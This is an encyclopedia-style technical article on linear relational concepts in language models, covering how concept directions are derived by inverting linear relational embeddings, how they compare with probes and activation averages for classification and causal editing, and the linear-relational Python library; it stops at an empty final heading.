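# Linear Relational Concepts in language models

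## Concept directions, probes and linear relational embeddings

A linear relational concept (LRC) is a direction in a language model's internal activations that represents one human-readable concept, such as "located in the country of France". Chanin, Hunter and Camburu (2023) proposed the method in *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models* and presented it the following year at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference. The direction can be used to detect the concept, since the activation for "Paris" should point along it and the activation for "Berlin" should not. It can also be used to change the model's output. For example, adding the France direction to the activation for "London" and subtracting the England direction may lead the model to place London in France. Chanin and colleagues find the direction by approximating the model's step from a subject (Paris)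 to an object (France) with a linear map, then running the map backwards.

### Concepts as directions

A transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has a vector called its hidden activation. In Llama2-7b, one of the two models in the LRC experiments, this vector has 4,096 coordinates. In each layer, an attention sublayer adds information from earlier tokens to the vector, and a small feed-forward network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) adds the result of a computation on that token alone. After the last layer, a decoder head turns the last token's activation into a probability for every possible next token.

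Individual coordinates often respond to several concepts at once, so researchers look for directions, which are weighted combinations of coordinates. The idea that networks represent concepts as directions is called the linear representation hypothesis. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, link its popularity to older work on word vectors, where "king" minus "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman", as if one vector captured the change of gender. They also list counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which transformers arrange in a circle that no single direction can capture. In their view, it makes little sense to ask whether the hypothesis is true without specifying the model, layer, concept and data. One must also distinguish between the claim that a linear function can read a concept from an activation and the claim that the model's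 later layers use the concept to produce the output.

### Probes and their weakness

The usual way to find a concept direction is to train a probe, a simple classifier that detects a property from hidden activations. For "located in France", one would collect activations for cities in France and cities elsewhere, fit a linear classifier, and use its weight vector as the direction.

A probe's high accuracy shows that the activations contain information correlated with the concept, but not that the model relies on that information. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, attributes this problem to the two separate rounds of training. The model learns its own task first, and the probe later learns from the model's frozen activations, without reference to what the model does with them. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) demonstrates one way a probe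 can mislead, using a classifier trained so that its internal representation lacks the concept. When the concept was uncorrelated with the classifier's main task, a probe for it scored about 50%, which is chance. As the experimenters raised the correlation, the probe's accuracy rose even though the concept was still absent, because the probe had picked up the main-task feature instead.

Even a concept that the model does represent may not affect the output, because later layers may never use it, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes in its survey of interpretability research. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends treating probes as a source of hypotheses and confirming those hypotheses by intervening on the model.

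Recent evidence suggests that the gap between detecting a concept and changing it is systematic. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) built a continuous family of directions for truthfulness and for sentiment in three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. One end of this family is the difference between the average activations of the two classes. The other end is a discriminant, which tilts that difference away from directions in which members of the same class vary a lot. The tilt helps to tell the classes apart, but it also turns the vector away from the line along which they differ. With side effects on unrelated text held equal, the best direction for steering was nearer the difference in averages than the best direction for detection was in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. Sadeghi and Becker computed their directions in closed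 form, so the result doesn't automatically apply to every trained probe, but it makes it risky to assume that a direction that detects a concept well will also edit it well.

Chanin and colleagues also worried about correlated features, and about the many training examples a probe may need in a space of thousands of dimensions. Instead of training a probe, they looked for a direction in the model's own computation.

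### Where the model holds a fact

The method works on facts that consist of a subject, a relation and an object. In "Paris is located in the country of France", Paris is the subject, France is the object, and the words between them express the relation. Here, a concept is a relation paired with one object, such as "located in country: France". One looks for the concept in the activation vector at the subject's last token, which is "lin" if the model splits "Berlin" into "Ber" and "lin".

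That choice comes from work on how models recall facts. Each token in these models can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the last subject token is the only one in the name that can draw on all the others. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied this token's activations in GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion). They passed intermediate activations through the decoder head and looked at the 50 highest-scoring tokens, which for "Iron Man" included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". In the later layers, close to half of the top tokens were words that occur in Wikipedia passages about the subject. For the average of the subject's token embeddings, before any layer had acted, the share was about 4% in GPT-2 and 12% in GPT-J. Switching off sublayers showed that the early MLPs add most of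 this subject-related information.

Geva and colleagues then blocked the final position of the prompt from attending to the subject. In the middle and upper layers, this cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. So the early layers add facts about the subject to its activation, the relation reaches the end of the prompt, and attention heads there extract the matching fact. They saw this pattern of extraction in about 70% of predictions. It remains an open question what kind of function maps the subject's enriched activation to the answer.

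### The linear relational embedding

Linear relational embedding is much older than transformers. Paccanaro and Hinton (2000), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts using Linear Relational Embedding*, represented each concept as a vector and each relation as a matrix, so that multiplying the two gives roughly the vector of the related concept. Their simplest illustration places the digits 0 to 9 around a circle, 36 degrees apart. The relation "+3" (with 9 followed by 0) is then a rotation by 108 degrees, which takes 4, at 144 degrees, to 7, at 252. Their program learned an equivalent arrangement from 70 of the 90 possible triplets (starting digit, relation, resulting digit) and completed the remaining 20 correctly. They also applied the method to family trees, with relations such as father and aunt.

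Paccanaro and Hinton had to learn the vectors and the matrices together. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024, asked whether a trained language model already contains such maps. Let s be the subject's activation at some intermediate layer and o the final-layer activation from which the model predicts the object's first token. Everything the model does in between is a function F, so that o = F(s, c), where c is the surrounding text that expresses the relation. F is far from linear as a whole. Near any particular subject s₀, though, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

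F(s, c) ≈ F(s₀, c) + W(s − s₀) = Ws + b, with b = F(s₀, c) − Ws₀.

Here W is the Jacobian of F at s₀, the matrix of partial derivatives that measure how much each output coordinate changes with each input coordinate. Automatic differentiation computes W directly from the model, without additional training.

An expansion around Paris is only guaranteed to be good for subjects close to Paris. To get one map for the whole relation, Hernandez and colleagues averaged over n = 8 example subjects sᵢ, each with its own prompt cᵢ:

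W = mean over i of ∂F/∂s at (sᵢ, cᵢ)

b = mean over i of [F(sᵢ, cᵢ) − (∂F/∂s) sᵢ]

The other seven examples come before each prompt, with their answers, which makes the model more likely to answer in the intended way. Together, W and b are the linear relational embedding (LRE) of the relation. Averaging recovers the right W and b if F is linear plus an error whose value and slope both average to zero across subjects. This is an assumption about the model, and it has to be tested by experiment for each relation.

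In practice the averaged W turned out too shallow. Hernandez and colleagues suspected layer normalisation, a rescaling step inside the transformer that preserves an activation's direction and discards its size. For four relations they compared the actual change in the output between pairs of subjects with the change W predicts, and the actual one was on average 2.5 to 4.3 times as large. They therefore multiplied W by a constant β:

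LRE(s) = βWs + b

They set β once for each language model, at 2.25 for GPT-J. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, explain why a value above 1 helps. They use a slight variant in which β also scales the Jacobian term inside b, and the prediction then splits into two parts:

mean of F(sᵢ) + β · mean of [Jᵢ(s − sᵢ)]

where Jᵢ is the Jacobian at example i. The part on the left is the same for every subject. Unless β lifts the part on the right, the common part dominates and the map returns much the same object whatever the subject.

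### Faithfulness and causality

Hernandez and colleagues judged an LRE by two measures. One, faithfulness, is the share of new subjects for which the LRE's output, passed through the decoder head, gives the same top token as the full model. An LRE that reproduced the model's mistakes would therefore still be faithful.

Causality tests whether the map also works in reverse. Take a subject s with object o (Miles Davis, trumpet) and another subject s' with object o' (Cat Stevens, guitar). If the LRE holds for both, subtracting one equation from the other gives o' − o = βW(s' − s), and solving for the difference between the subjects gives the edit. Hernandez and colleagues found that edits needed to be larger than this formula implies, so they dropped the factor 1/β:

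Δs = W†(o' − o)

W† is a low-rank pseudo-inverse, an approximate inverse that keeps only the largest singular values of W so that noise in the small ones doesn't dominate the result. The edit adds Δs to the activation of "Miles Davis" at one layer, and the remaining layers then run as usual. It succeeds only if the new object, guitar, becomes the model's top prediction.

### What the original experiments found

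For these tests, Hernandez and colleagues assembled a dataset of 47 relations and over 10,000 facts, which Chanin and colleagues later reused. It has 26 factual relations, 8 commonsense relations (such as the colour of a fruit), 6 linguistic relations (such as the past tense of a verb) and 7 relations that capture social bias (such as the gender a model associates with an occupation). The factual relations account for almost 90% of the examples. The tests included only facts that the model being tested got right.

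In 48% of the relations the LRE gave the model's own answer for a majority of subjects. The spread was very wide. These are some of the scores on GPT-J, where the number of possible objects gives an idea of how hard each relation is:

| Relation | Possible objects | Faithfulness | Causality |
|---|---|---|---|
| adjective, comparative form | 57 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| occupation, gender | 2 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
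| country, capital city | 24 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| person, occupation | 31 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| company, headquarters | 163 | 0.21 | 0.49 |
| person, father | 968 | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| company, CEO | 287 | 0.06 | 0.31 |

A high faithfulness score means little by itself when a relation has only two possible answers, and much more for comparatives, which have 57. Low scores can't be explained by the model not knowing the answers. GPT-J correctly named the CEOs of dozens of companies, yet none of the linear methods that Hernandez and colleagues tried got above 6% faithfulness on that relation, at any layer. They concluded that the model must use a more complicated, non-linear procedure for it. Eight examples per map were little evidence for that conclusion, and *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026), using more data per relation, reports linear encoding in cases where they had found none. Scores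 also vary widely between relations on the newer model OLMo-3-7B, where Rohweder and colleagues measured 87.5% for capital cities and 7.5% for fathers. Later explanations for this variation include how often the subject and object occur together in the training text, and how prominently the subject's activation carries the answer.

Simpler maps were less faithful than the LRE, whether they decoded s directly, added a constant vector to it, or used a linear regression fitted to the same eight examples. An LRE applied to the subject's raw embedding was also less faithful, which fits the finding of Geva and colleagues that early layers add facts to the subject's representation. For "plays the sport of", faithfulness held up from about layer 7 to layer 17 of GPT-J's 28 and then collapsed. The collapse disappeared when the prompt put the object directly after the subject. Hernandez and colleagues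 took this as a sign that late layers drop facts about the subject in favour of predicting the next word.

Edits succeeded more often than predictions on GPT-J, with a mean causality of 0.81 against a mean faithfulness of 0.59. The causality figure is favourable because Hernandez and colleagues chose the layer and the rank of W† separately for each relation to maximise it. Their comparison with an upper bound, in which they replaced the activation of Miles Davis outright with that of Cat Stevens, is a fairer test. On the relations they plotted, the LRE edit followed this bound closely across layers, which is good evidence that W† recovers something close to the activation of a real guitarist.

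Faithfulness and causality had a correlation of 0.84 across relations, so the relations where an LRE predicts well are mostly those where it also edits well. Some of that agreement comes from tuning, because Hernandez and colleagues picked β = 2.25 to give the best match between the two measures. At β = 1, the correlation was 0.58. The correlation was 0.74 when layer and rank were chosen for faithfulness instead of causality.

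They also used LREs to read out facts that the model was not about to state. For example, if a prompt repeats the falsehood that the capital of England is Oslo, GPT-J will repeat it too. Across 11,891 prompts of this kind, the model's top prediction was the true object 2% of the time. An LRE applied to the last mention of the subject ranked the true object first 54% of the time.

Two restrictions apply to all of these results. The LRE models only the first token of the object, so it can't distinguish "Bill Gates" from "Bill of Rights". This does little harm for most relations in the dataset, but the 69 universities have only 37 distinct first tokens in GPT-J's vocabulary, and the 968 fathers have 400. The object's activation also has to come from the final layer, because measuring faithfulness involves using the decoder head to turn the LRE's output into a word. Chanin and colleagues invert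 the LRE instead of decoding its output, so they can average over all of an object's tokens and take its activation from an earlier layer.

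## How a concept direction is computed

To find the direction for "located in country: France", Chanin and colleagues first fit one LRE to the whole relation "located in country". They then invert it and feed it the activations from which the model predicts "France". For other countries, they use the same inverted LRE and change only the input.

### The algorithm

The method starts with prompts that share a template, such as "{} is located in the country of", with a different city in the gap. Chanin and colleagues discard every prompt that the model answers wrongly. If it continues "Paris is located in the country of" with "Japan", they assume that its activations lack the fact and that the example would only add noise. This filter doesn't remove correct guesses, though. GPT-J gives Clint Eastwood as the father of almost any invented person called Eastwood, so a right answer about a real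 Eastwood doesn't prove that the model has stored the fact.

From the remaining prompts they take 20, spread as evenly as possible over the objects. Four other examples of the relation, complete with answers, go before each prompt. They compute W and b as in the original LRE, but they change what counts as the output. They read the object's activation at an object layer before the final one, and they average it over all the object's tokens:

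mean of o over the object's tokens = F(s, c) ≈ Ws + b

For an object with only one token, the averaging changes nothing. The scaling constant β does not affect the final concept direction. Multiplying W by β divides its inverse by β, which changes only the length of the resulting vector, and the method discards that length.

Solving the equation for s gives the inverted LRE:

R†(o) = W†(o − b)

This turns an object's activation into an estimate of the subject activation that led to it. For France, Chanin and colleagues put the object activation from every French training example through R†, average the results and scale the average to unit length:

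ṽ = mean of W†(o − b)

v = ṽ / ‖ṽ‖

The unit vector v is the LRC. To classify a new city, one takes the dot product of its activation with the LRC of each country and picks the country with the highest value. Every object needs at least one training example, so the method cannot compute a direction for a country missing from the prompts.

The bias b can affect the classification only because the method divides each country's vector by its own length. Without that division, b would lower every country's score by the same amount, (W†b)·a, where a is the new city's activation, and the order of the countries would not change.

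The main experiments used these settings:

| Setting | Llama2-7b | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Subject layer | 17 | 14 |
| Object layer | 21 | 20 |
| Examples per LRE | 20 | 20 |
| Rank of W† | 192 | 192 |

W therefore approximates four layers of processing in Llama2-7b and six in GPT-J, whereas the original LRE ran to the final layer. Chanin and colleagues used the same layers and rank for all relations, while Hernandez and colleagues tuned both separately for each relation. The experiments that varied the layers or the rank used fewer examples, five per LRE, to save computation.

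### Why the inverse is low-rank

Singular value decomposition splits W into perpendicular input directions q₁, q₂, ..., matching perpendicular output directions u₁, u₂, ..., and a non-negative singular value σᵢ for each pair. A step of length 1 along qᵢ moves the output by σᵢ along uᵢ, so the input directions with large singular values are the changes in the subject's activation that affect the object's activation most.

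Inverting W means dividing by its singular values, so small singular values can distort the result. Suppose W = diag(2, 0.01) and the object activation for France differs from the one for England by (1, 0.1). The full inverse divides the first coordinate by 2 and the second by 0.01, which gives (0.5, 10), or about (0.05, 1.00) when scaled to unit length. The result lies almost entirely along the second coordinate, even though that coordinate of the subject's activation hardly affects the output. If the 0.1 was an error in the linear approximation, the inverse has magnified it a hundredfold.

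A rank-1 inverse keeps only the singular value 2 and returns (0.5, 0). Applying W to this vector gives (1, 0), which misses the wanted difference by just 0.1. In general, the low-rank pseudo-inverse of rank k is

W† = sum over the k largest σᵢ of (1/σᵢ) qᵢuᵢᵀ

Hernandez and colleagues saw this asymmetry when they varied the rank. Causality rose up to a rank of about 256 and then fell, while faithfulness stayed level. Predicting an object multiplies by the small singular values, so they do little harm, but an edit divides by them, which magnifies their effect.

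Chanin and colleagues ran a similar sweep for LRCs on Llama2-7b. Classification accuracy and causality both peaked near rank 200, out of a possible 4,096, and a low-rank inverse that left out more than 95% of the singular values did far better than a full one. They think leaving these out is probably what lets LRCs generalise to new subjects. The sweep used the same relations dataset as their main benchmark, so the rank of 192 is partly tuned to that dataset.

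The low rank also restricts every LRC of a relation to a combination of the same 192 input directions, so the classifier ignores everything else in a city's activation. A feature that correlates with being in France but hardly affects the object's activation should mostly fall outside those directions. An ordinary probe can use any feature that separates the training examples.

### The link to the earlier edit

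Before the scaling to unit length, the difference between two LRCs is exactly the edit that Hernandez and colleagues used to test causality. Write ō for the average object activation of a country. The bias cancels:

ṽ(France) − ṽ(England) = W†(ō(France) − b) − W†(ō(England) − b) = W†(ō(France) − ō(England))

This is their Δs = W†(o' − o), with averages in place of single activations. (Chanin and colleagues print the earlier formula as W†(o − o'), which would push the subject away from the new object. Their own edits have the right sign, since they subtract the old concept and add the new one.)

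After scaling, the match is only approximate. For example, if ṽ(France) is twice as long as ṽ(England), subtracting the unit vectors gives England twice its original weight relative to France, so the bias no longer cancels.

### Reading a concept and writing it

An LRC has two jobs, detecting a concept and changing it, and the algebra of the LRE recommends a different vector for each. For detection, a natural way to score how well an object o fits a subject s is to compare o with the LRE's prediction:

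o · (Ws + b) = (Wᵀo) · s + o · b

The term o · b is constant for each object, so all the information about the subject comes through the vector Wᵀo, where Wᵀ is the transpose of W. This vector is the direction for reading the concept. For editing, the pseudo-inverse gives the smallest change to the subject that produces a given change in the output, as closely as its rank allows.

Both vectors are combinations of the same input directions. The transpose multiplies the component along each one by its singular value, and the pseudo-inverse divides by it. With W = diag(2, 0.5) and a wanted output change of (1, 1), the two vectors are

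Wᵀo = (2, 0.5)

W†o = (0.5, 2)

The two vectors have the same length. Adding the transpose vector to the subject changes the output by (4, 0.25). This raises the score by 4.25, the most any step of this length can achieve, but nearly all the change is in one coordinate. Adding the pseudo-inverse vector changes the output by (1, 1), exactly as intended, but raises the score by only 2. The vectors point the same way only if all the singular values involved are equal.

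Chanin and colleagues use the W† vector for both jobs and don't test Wᵀo as a classifier. That the W† vector classifies at all needs an explanation, and the likeliest is that it approximates a typical subject. Suppose the LRE were exact, and let s̄ be the average activation of the French cities in the training set. Then ō − b = Ws̄, and

ṽ = W†Ws̄ = Ps̄

where P is the projection onto the 192 input directions that W† keeps. The LRC would be the average French city with the other directions removed. A new French city should resemble this prototype more than it resembles the prototypes of other countries, which gives it a higher dot product.

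Prototypes work as classifiers in this setting. One baseline averages the subject activations for each object, without an LRE, and its accuracy on Llama2-7b was 0.70. The comparisons don't include the projected average Ps̄, which would have shown how much of an LRC's performance comes from choosing the right directions and how much from the object activations.

### The same-object test

Since the LRE is only a step in computing an LRC, one could also fit a separate LRE for each concept. The LRE for "located in country: France" would naturally be fit on French cities. Chanin and colleagues tried this on Llama2-7b with a single example per LRE, because many objects in the dataset have only one training example and they didn't want the number of examples to influence the result.

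The direction performed much better when the example had a different object from the same relation, such as a Chinese city for the France direction, than when it had the same object as the LRC, which would be the obvious choice. Accuracy was 0.69 with a different object and 0.31 with the same one, and causality was 0.70 and 0.31. Chanin and colleagues suspect that examples with other objects have a regularising effect, keeping the direction from fitting one example too closely, but they leave the result unexplained.

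The formulas suggest a more specific explanation, though it is an inference that no experiment has tested. With a single example, whose subject and object activations are s₁ and o₁, the bias is b = o₁ − Ws₁. If that example is Paris and the concept is France, then every o that goes into the LRC is also an activation for France, and so close to o₁. The object activations nearly cancel:

o − b = (o − o₁) + Ws₁ ≈ Ws₁

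The LRC is then roughly W†Ws₁ = Ps₁, a projected copy of the activation for Paris. It includes whatever is specific to Paris, and the object activations contribute almost nothing to it.

Now suppose that the example is Shanghai, with activations s₂ and o₂. The same steps give

ṽ = Ps₂ + W†(ō − o₂)

which is the projected activation for Shanghai plus the edit that turns China into France. If the LRE were exact, this sum would equal the projected average of the French cities, so there would be little reason for it to do much better than a copy of Paris. But the LRE isn't exact: W is too shallow, which is why Hernandez and colleagues needed β. The inverse of a map that is too shallow exaggerates, so W† would overstate the difference between a French and a Chinese city. If it does so by a factor of 3, which is within the range they measured in GPT-J, the sum becomes

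ṽ ≈ P(3s̄ − 2s₂)

This vector lies beyond the typical French city, on the side away from Shanghai, so unlike a copy of Paris, it exaggerates what distinguishes France from China. That range comes from a different model and from LREs that ran to the final layer, so the exaggeration in Llama2-7b could be larger or smaller.

The lack of an exaggerated contrast can't fully explain why the same-object version's accuracy fell to 0.31, because the baseline that averages subject activations also lacks one and its accuracy was 0.70. Another cause may be that each concept now has its own LRE, and therefore its own projection P. A projection that happens to keep more of what all cities have in common could give its country a high score for every city. An exaggerated contrast might outweigh this effect, which would explain why LREs with a different object are less affected. Scoring the vectors Ps₁ directly,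 once with separate projections and once with a shared one, would test both parts of this explanation.

In the standard method, the 20 examples cover many objects, so b reflects an average object and o − b retains the difference between France and that average. Chanin and colleagues say that including different objects is essential.

### The linear-relational library

David Chanin maintains a Python library called linear-relational, which works with PyTorch and decoder-only language models from Hugging Face, such as GPT and Llama models. Its Trainer class carries out the steps above. By default, it drops prompts that the model answers wrongly and averages over all the object's tokens.

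The example on Linear-Relational's *Basic usage* page uses GPT-2 and four prompts, which place Paris in France, Shanghai in China, Kyoto in Japan and San Jose in Costa Rica. From these prompts, a Trainer with subject layer 8, object layer 10 and rank 50 produces one LRC per country. The ConceptMatcher class then compares these LRCs with the subject of any sentence. Given "Beijing is a northern city", it returns "located in country: China" with a score of 0.832, although Beijing was not in the training prompts and the sentence doesn't mention a country.

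CausalEditor changes a model's answer by editing its activations as it runs. To make the model place Shanghai in France, the user names the concept to remove and the one to add, and chooses whether to edit one layer or all of them. The strength of the edit needs tuning for each model. For the same single-layer edit, the documentation uses a multiplier of 1.0 and PyPI's *Linear-Relational* page uses 3.0. Both use 0.1 when editing every layer, because a strong edit repeated at each layer would overwhelm the rest of the activation.

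According to Linear-Relational's *Advanced usage* page, users can also fit the LRE, invert it and compute the concepts in separate calls. They can even supply a different inverted LRE for each object, which is enough to repeat the same-object test.

The library is free to use under the MIT licence, but development seems to have stopped. Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, lists 17 versions of *linear-relational* between November 2023 and August 2024. The last, 0.6.2, was still the current version on PyPI, the main index of Python packages, in February 2026.

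The code for the paper's experiments is in a separate repository, linear-relational-concepts, also under the MIT licence. One function runs the Llama2 benchmark and returns each method's accuracy and causality. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Linear Relational Concepts* entry, the repository depends on version 0.2.1 of the library and on PyTorch 2.0.0, so anyone reproducing the published numbers should install those versions instead of the latest ones.

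## Tests against probes and tests of causal edits

Chanin and colleagues compared LRCs with a trained probe and plain averages of activations on Llama2-7b and GPT-J. On average, LRCs beat both alternatives at classification and editing. They beat the probe by a large and consistent margin at editing. Their lead over the probe at classification is smaller than the average scores suggest, and there may be no lead on GPT-J.

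### The benchmark

The tests use the relations dataset from the original LRE experiments, without its one-to-one relations. In "capital city", for example, each capital belongs to one country, so a concept has only one subject, which can't be in both the training and test sets. This leaves 39 of the 47 relations, with 10,671 facts. Chanin and colleagues then removed every fact the model got wrong, and any relation with fewer than five test facts.

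They used half of the facts in each relation for training and half for testing, kept at least one training example per object, and repeated the experiment with five random splits. Unlike the training prompts, the test prompts did not begin with solved examples, so each direction was tested on a different kind of prompt from the ones that produced it. Each test set contained about 3,300 facts for Llama2-7b and 2,200 for GPT-J.

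Every method picks the object with the highest dot product. The final score is an average over relations, so a relation with ten facts counts as much as one with a thousand.

One baseline is a linear support vector machine (SVM), a probe that separates two classes with the widest possible margin. Here it has no bias term, so it is only a direction, like an LRC. The other baseline, input averaging, takes the mean activation of an object's training subjects. Both baselines use the same subject layer as the LRC, and their vectors also have unit length. The benchmark includes a variant of the LRC that uses only the object's first token, at the final layer, which approximates inverting an original LRE.

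| Method | Llama2-7b accuracy | Llama2-7b causality | GPT-J accuracy | GPT-J causality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRC | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| LRC, first token, final layer | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| SVM | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Input averaging | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.56 |

Standard deviations across the five splits were between 0.01 and 0.03.

The standard LRC classifies better than the final-layer variant, by 7 percentage points on Llama2-7b and 3 on GPT-J. In causal edits, the two tie on Llama2-7b, and the variant is slightly ahead on GPT-J. They differ in both the object layer and the number of object tokens, but about 98% of the test facts on GPT-J had one-token objects, so the standard LRC's earlier object layer must account for nearly all of the classification improvement on that model.

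Llama2-7b answered many more questions with longer objects, and 28% of its test facts had objects of two or more tokens. When Chanin and colleagues varied the object layer from 18 to 31 on this model, earlier layers gave better results for both short and long objects, but the improvement was much larger for long ones. This is probably because the final layer's activation is specialised for predicting the next token, so it contains less information about the rest of a long name.

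### How solid is the lead over the SVM?

For each split, Chanin and colleagues also tested whether the difference between the LRC and the SVM was statistically significant. They pooled all facts for this test, so large relations carry more weight than in the main results. The table gives the LRC's lead in percentage points:

| Measure | Lead, averaged over relations | Lead in the five splits, facts pooled | Splits with a significant LRC lead |
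|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7b accuracy | 8 | 2.2 to 4.1 | 5 |
| GPT-J accuracy | 6 | −3.2 to 3.2 | 1 |
| Llama2-7b causality | 9 | 9.6 to 15.7 | 5 |
| GPT-J causality | 8 | 13.1 to 16.5 | 5 |

On GPT-J, the SVM classified better in two of the five splits, and the difference was significant in one of them (81.6% against 78.4%). Pooling shrinks the accuracy gap on both models, so the LRC's advantage is greater in relations with few facts. A method designed to need little training data should do well on those relations, but their scores are also the noisiest. Even on Llama2-7b, the SVM was the better classifier for some relations.

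Pooling widens the gap for edits, and the LRC clearly did better in all ten splits. Each split involved about 1,500 edits on Llama2-7b and just over 1,000 on GPT-J.

The significance test treats every fact as an independent trial, although all French cities in a test set depend on the same France direction. This exaggerates the certainty of the results. The test also ignores that both methods were tested on the same facts, which tends to have the opposite effect. The gap between the methods on edits is so large that a better test would be unlikely to overturn it, but the 2-to-4-point accuracy gain on Llama2-7b is less certain.

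### How the edit works

For each test subject, Chanin and colleagues picked a random new object, such as Germany for Paris. At every layer, they subtracted the France direction from the activation of the last subject token and added the Germany direction:

Δs⁽ˡ⁾ = β‖h⁽ˡ⁾‖(v_new − v_old)

Here h⁽ˡ⁾ is the token's activation at layer l, and β sets the strength of the edit. This β is unrelated to the constant that makes an LRE steeper. They tried values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.005 and chose 0.075 for Llama2-7b and 0.05 for GPT-J.

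If the edit happened only at layer 17, later tokens could still attend to the unedited "Paris" in all the earlier layers. Editing every layer prevents this, but it assumes that a direction computed at layer 17 means roughly the same thing in the other layers.

The size of the edit depends on the angle θ between the two directions. Since both have unit length,

‖v_new − v_old‖ = √(2 − 2 cos θ)

If they are perpendicular, this is √2, and with β = 0.075 the edit changes the activation by 0.075 × 1.414, or about 10.6% of its norm. On GPT-J, the change is 7.1%. These are the changes at one layer, but the edits accumulate from layer to layer, so the total by the last layers may be considerably larger.

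An edit counts as successful if the new object becomes more probable than the old one. The probability of an object with several tokens is that of its least likely token, so that long names aren't at a disadvantage. The original LRE experiments were stricter and required the new object to become the model's top prediction. Suppose an edit is meant to change "France" to "Germany", and the model then gives "Germany" a probability of 3%, "France" 2% and "Europe" 40%. This would be a success on the LRC benchmark but a failure in the LRE experiments. The score of 0.84 for LRCs on GPT-J is therefore not comparable with the 0.81 for LREs.

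The lower bar also makes it harder to judge the weaker scores. An edit that only destroyed the model's knowledge about Paris might leave France and Germany about equally likely, and would then succeed about half the time. Input averaging scores 0.55 and 0.56, which is close to that. The benchmark doesn't include edits along random directions of the same size, which would have shown how much of each score comes from disruption alone.

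The best subject layer also differs between editing and classification. On Llama2-7b, Chanin and colleagues computed LRCs at subject layers 10 to 21, with the object layer fixed at 22. Edits worked best with directions from the earlier layers, while classification accuracy kept rising up to layer 19. GPT-J showed the same trade-off. Classification is less accurate at the earlier layers because the MLPs haven't yet added all the relevant facts to the subject's activation. Layer 17, which the main benchmark uses, is a compromise, and the paper suggests that combining LRCs from several layers might avoid the trade-off.

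### Were the baselines strong enough?

Chanin and colleagues report one β per model and do not say whether they tuned it separately for each method. This could matter a lot, because the same β produces edits of different sizes for different methods. In input averaging, the average activations for France and Germany both include whatever cities have in common, so they probably point in similar directions. If the cosine between them were 0.9, the difference between the unit vectors would have a length of 0.45, and the edit on Llama2-7b would change the activation by 3.4% of its norm. For a relation with just two objects, the two SVM directions are exact opposites, and the edit would change the activation by 15% of its norm. Input averaging may therefore have edited badly because its edits were too small.

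There is some reason to suspect this. If two average activations have the same length, subtracting one unit vector from the other gives a vector along the difference in means. This is a standard direction for steering, which means changing a model's output by adding a vector to its activations. It did much worse than the SVM in the LRC benchmark, but in most later comparisons it steers at least as well as a probe.

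The largest of these tests is *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), which compared about a dozen methods on 500 concepts in two Gemma 2 models. Difference in means and a logistic-regression probe detected concepts about equally well, scoring 0.942 and 0.940, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. To test steering, Wu and colleagues had the models respond to ordinary instructions, and another language model graded the responses for fluency, relevance to the instruction and presence of the concept. On a combined scale from 0 to 2, difference in means scored 0.239 and the probe 0.098. The strength of the edit was chosen separately for each method and concept using half of the instructions, and the scores came from the other half, so an unsuitable strength is unlikely to explain the gap. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored much higher than either method, at 0.894.

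Results on this benchmark depend heavily on how carefully researchers set up a method. Sparse autoencoders, networks trained without labels to split activations into many separate features, scored only 0.165 in the original comparison. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used tagged forum posts to help select and label the features, and tuned the strength for each feature. The same kind of autoencoder then came close to LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning that had scored 0.615, but still fell short of prompting. Similar care might improve the baselines in the LRC benchmark, or the LRCs themselves.

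The choice between a probe and a difference in means seems to matter more for some concepts than for others. Sadeghi and Becker found that their best direction for detection had only 21% to 64% of the steering effect of the difference in means for truthfulness, but about the same effect for sentiment. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), the directions from logistic regression and from difference in means nearly coincided for compassion, with average cosines of 0.99 in a Llama model and 0.98 in a Qwen model. For honesty, the cosine was 0.94 in Llama but 0.80 in Qwen, where the two classes overlapped more.

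The LRC benchmark doesn't include logistic regression, but this is probably a minor gap for classification. In *SwordBench* (2026), a comparison on image models, linear SVMs and logistic regression were the best methods for detection and matched more complex, non-linear probes.

Leaving out a centred difference in means is more serious. Suppose that the part all city activations share has length 10. The French average also has a component of length 3 in a direction of its own, and the English average a component of length 1 in another, with all three directions perpendicular. A new French city has the shared part and a French component of only 0.5. Its dot products with the two unit-length averages are

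France: (100 + 1.5) / √109 = 9.72

England: 100 / √101 = 9.95

so input averaging places the city in England. If one first subtracts the shared part from both averages, the scores are 0.5 for France and 0 for England, and the answer is right. If inverting the LRE exaggerates the contrast between countries, as the same-object test suggests, LRCs would be less prone to this error. A centred baseline would show whether they do better because they use the model's own computation or just because they emphasise contrasts.

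### Side effects

An edit that changes the country of Paris should leave unrelated facts alone, such as which river runs through the city. The LRC benchmark compares only the probabilities of the old and new objects, so it can't detect damage to other facts or to the text that follows. Such damage is a real risk with stronger edits. Wu and colleagues found that increasing the strength of any steering method they tested made the responses less relevant to the instruction.

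Sadeghi and Becker measured side effects by the change in the model's next-token probabilities on neutral sentences from Wikipedia. Comparing LRCs with the baselines at equal side effects would account for such damage and avoid the problem of choosing one β for every method. Ideally, side effects would be measured on other facts about the edited subject as well as on neutral text.

### Results on newer models

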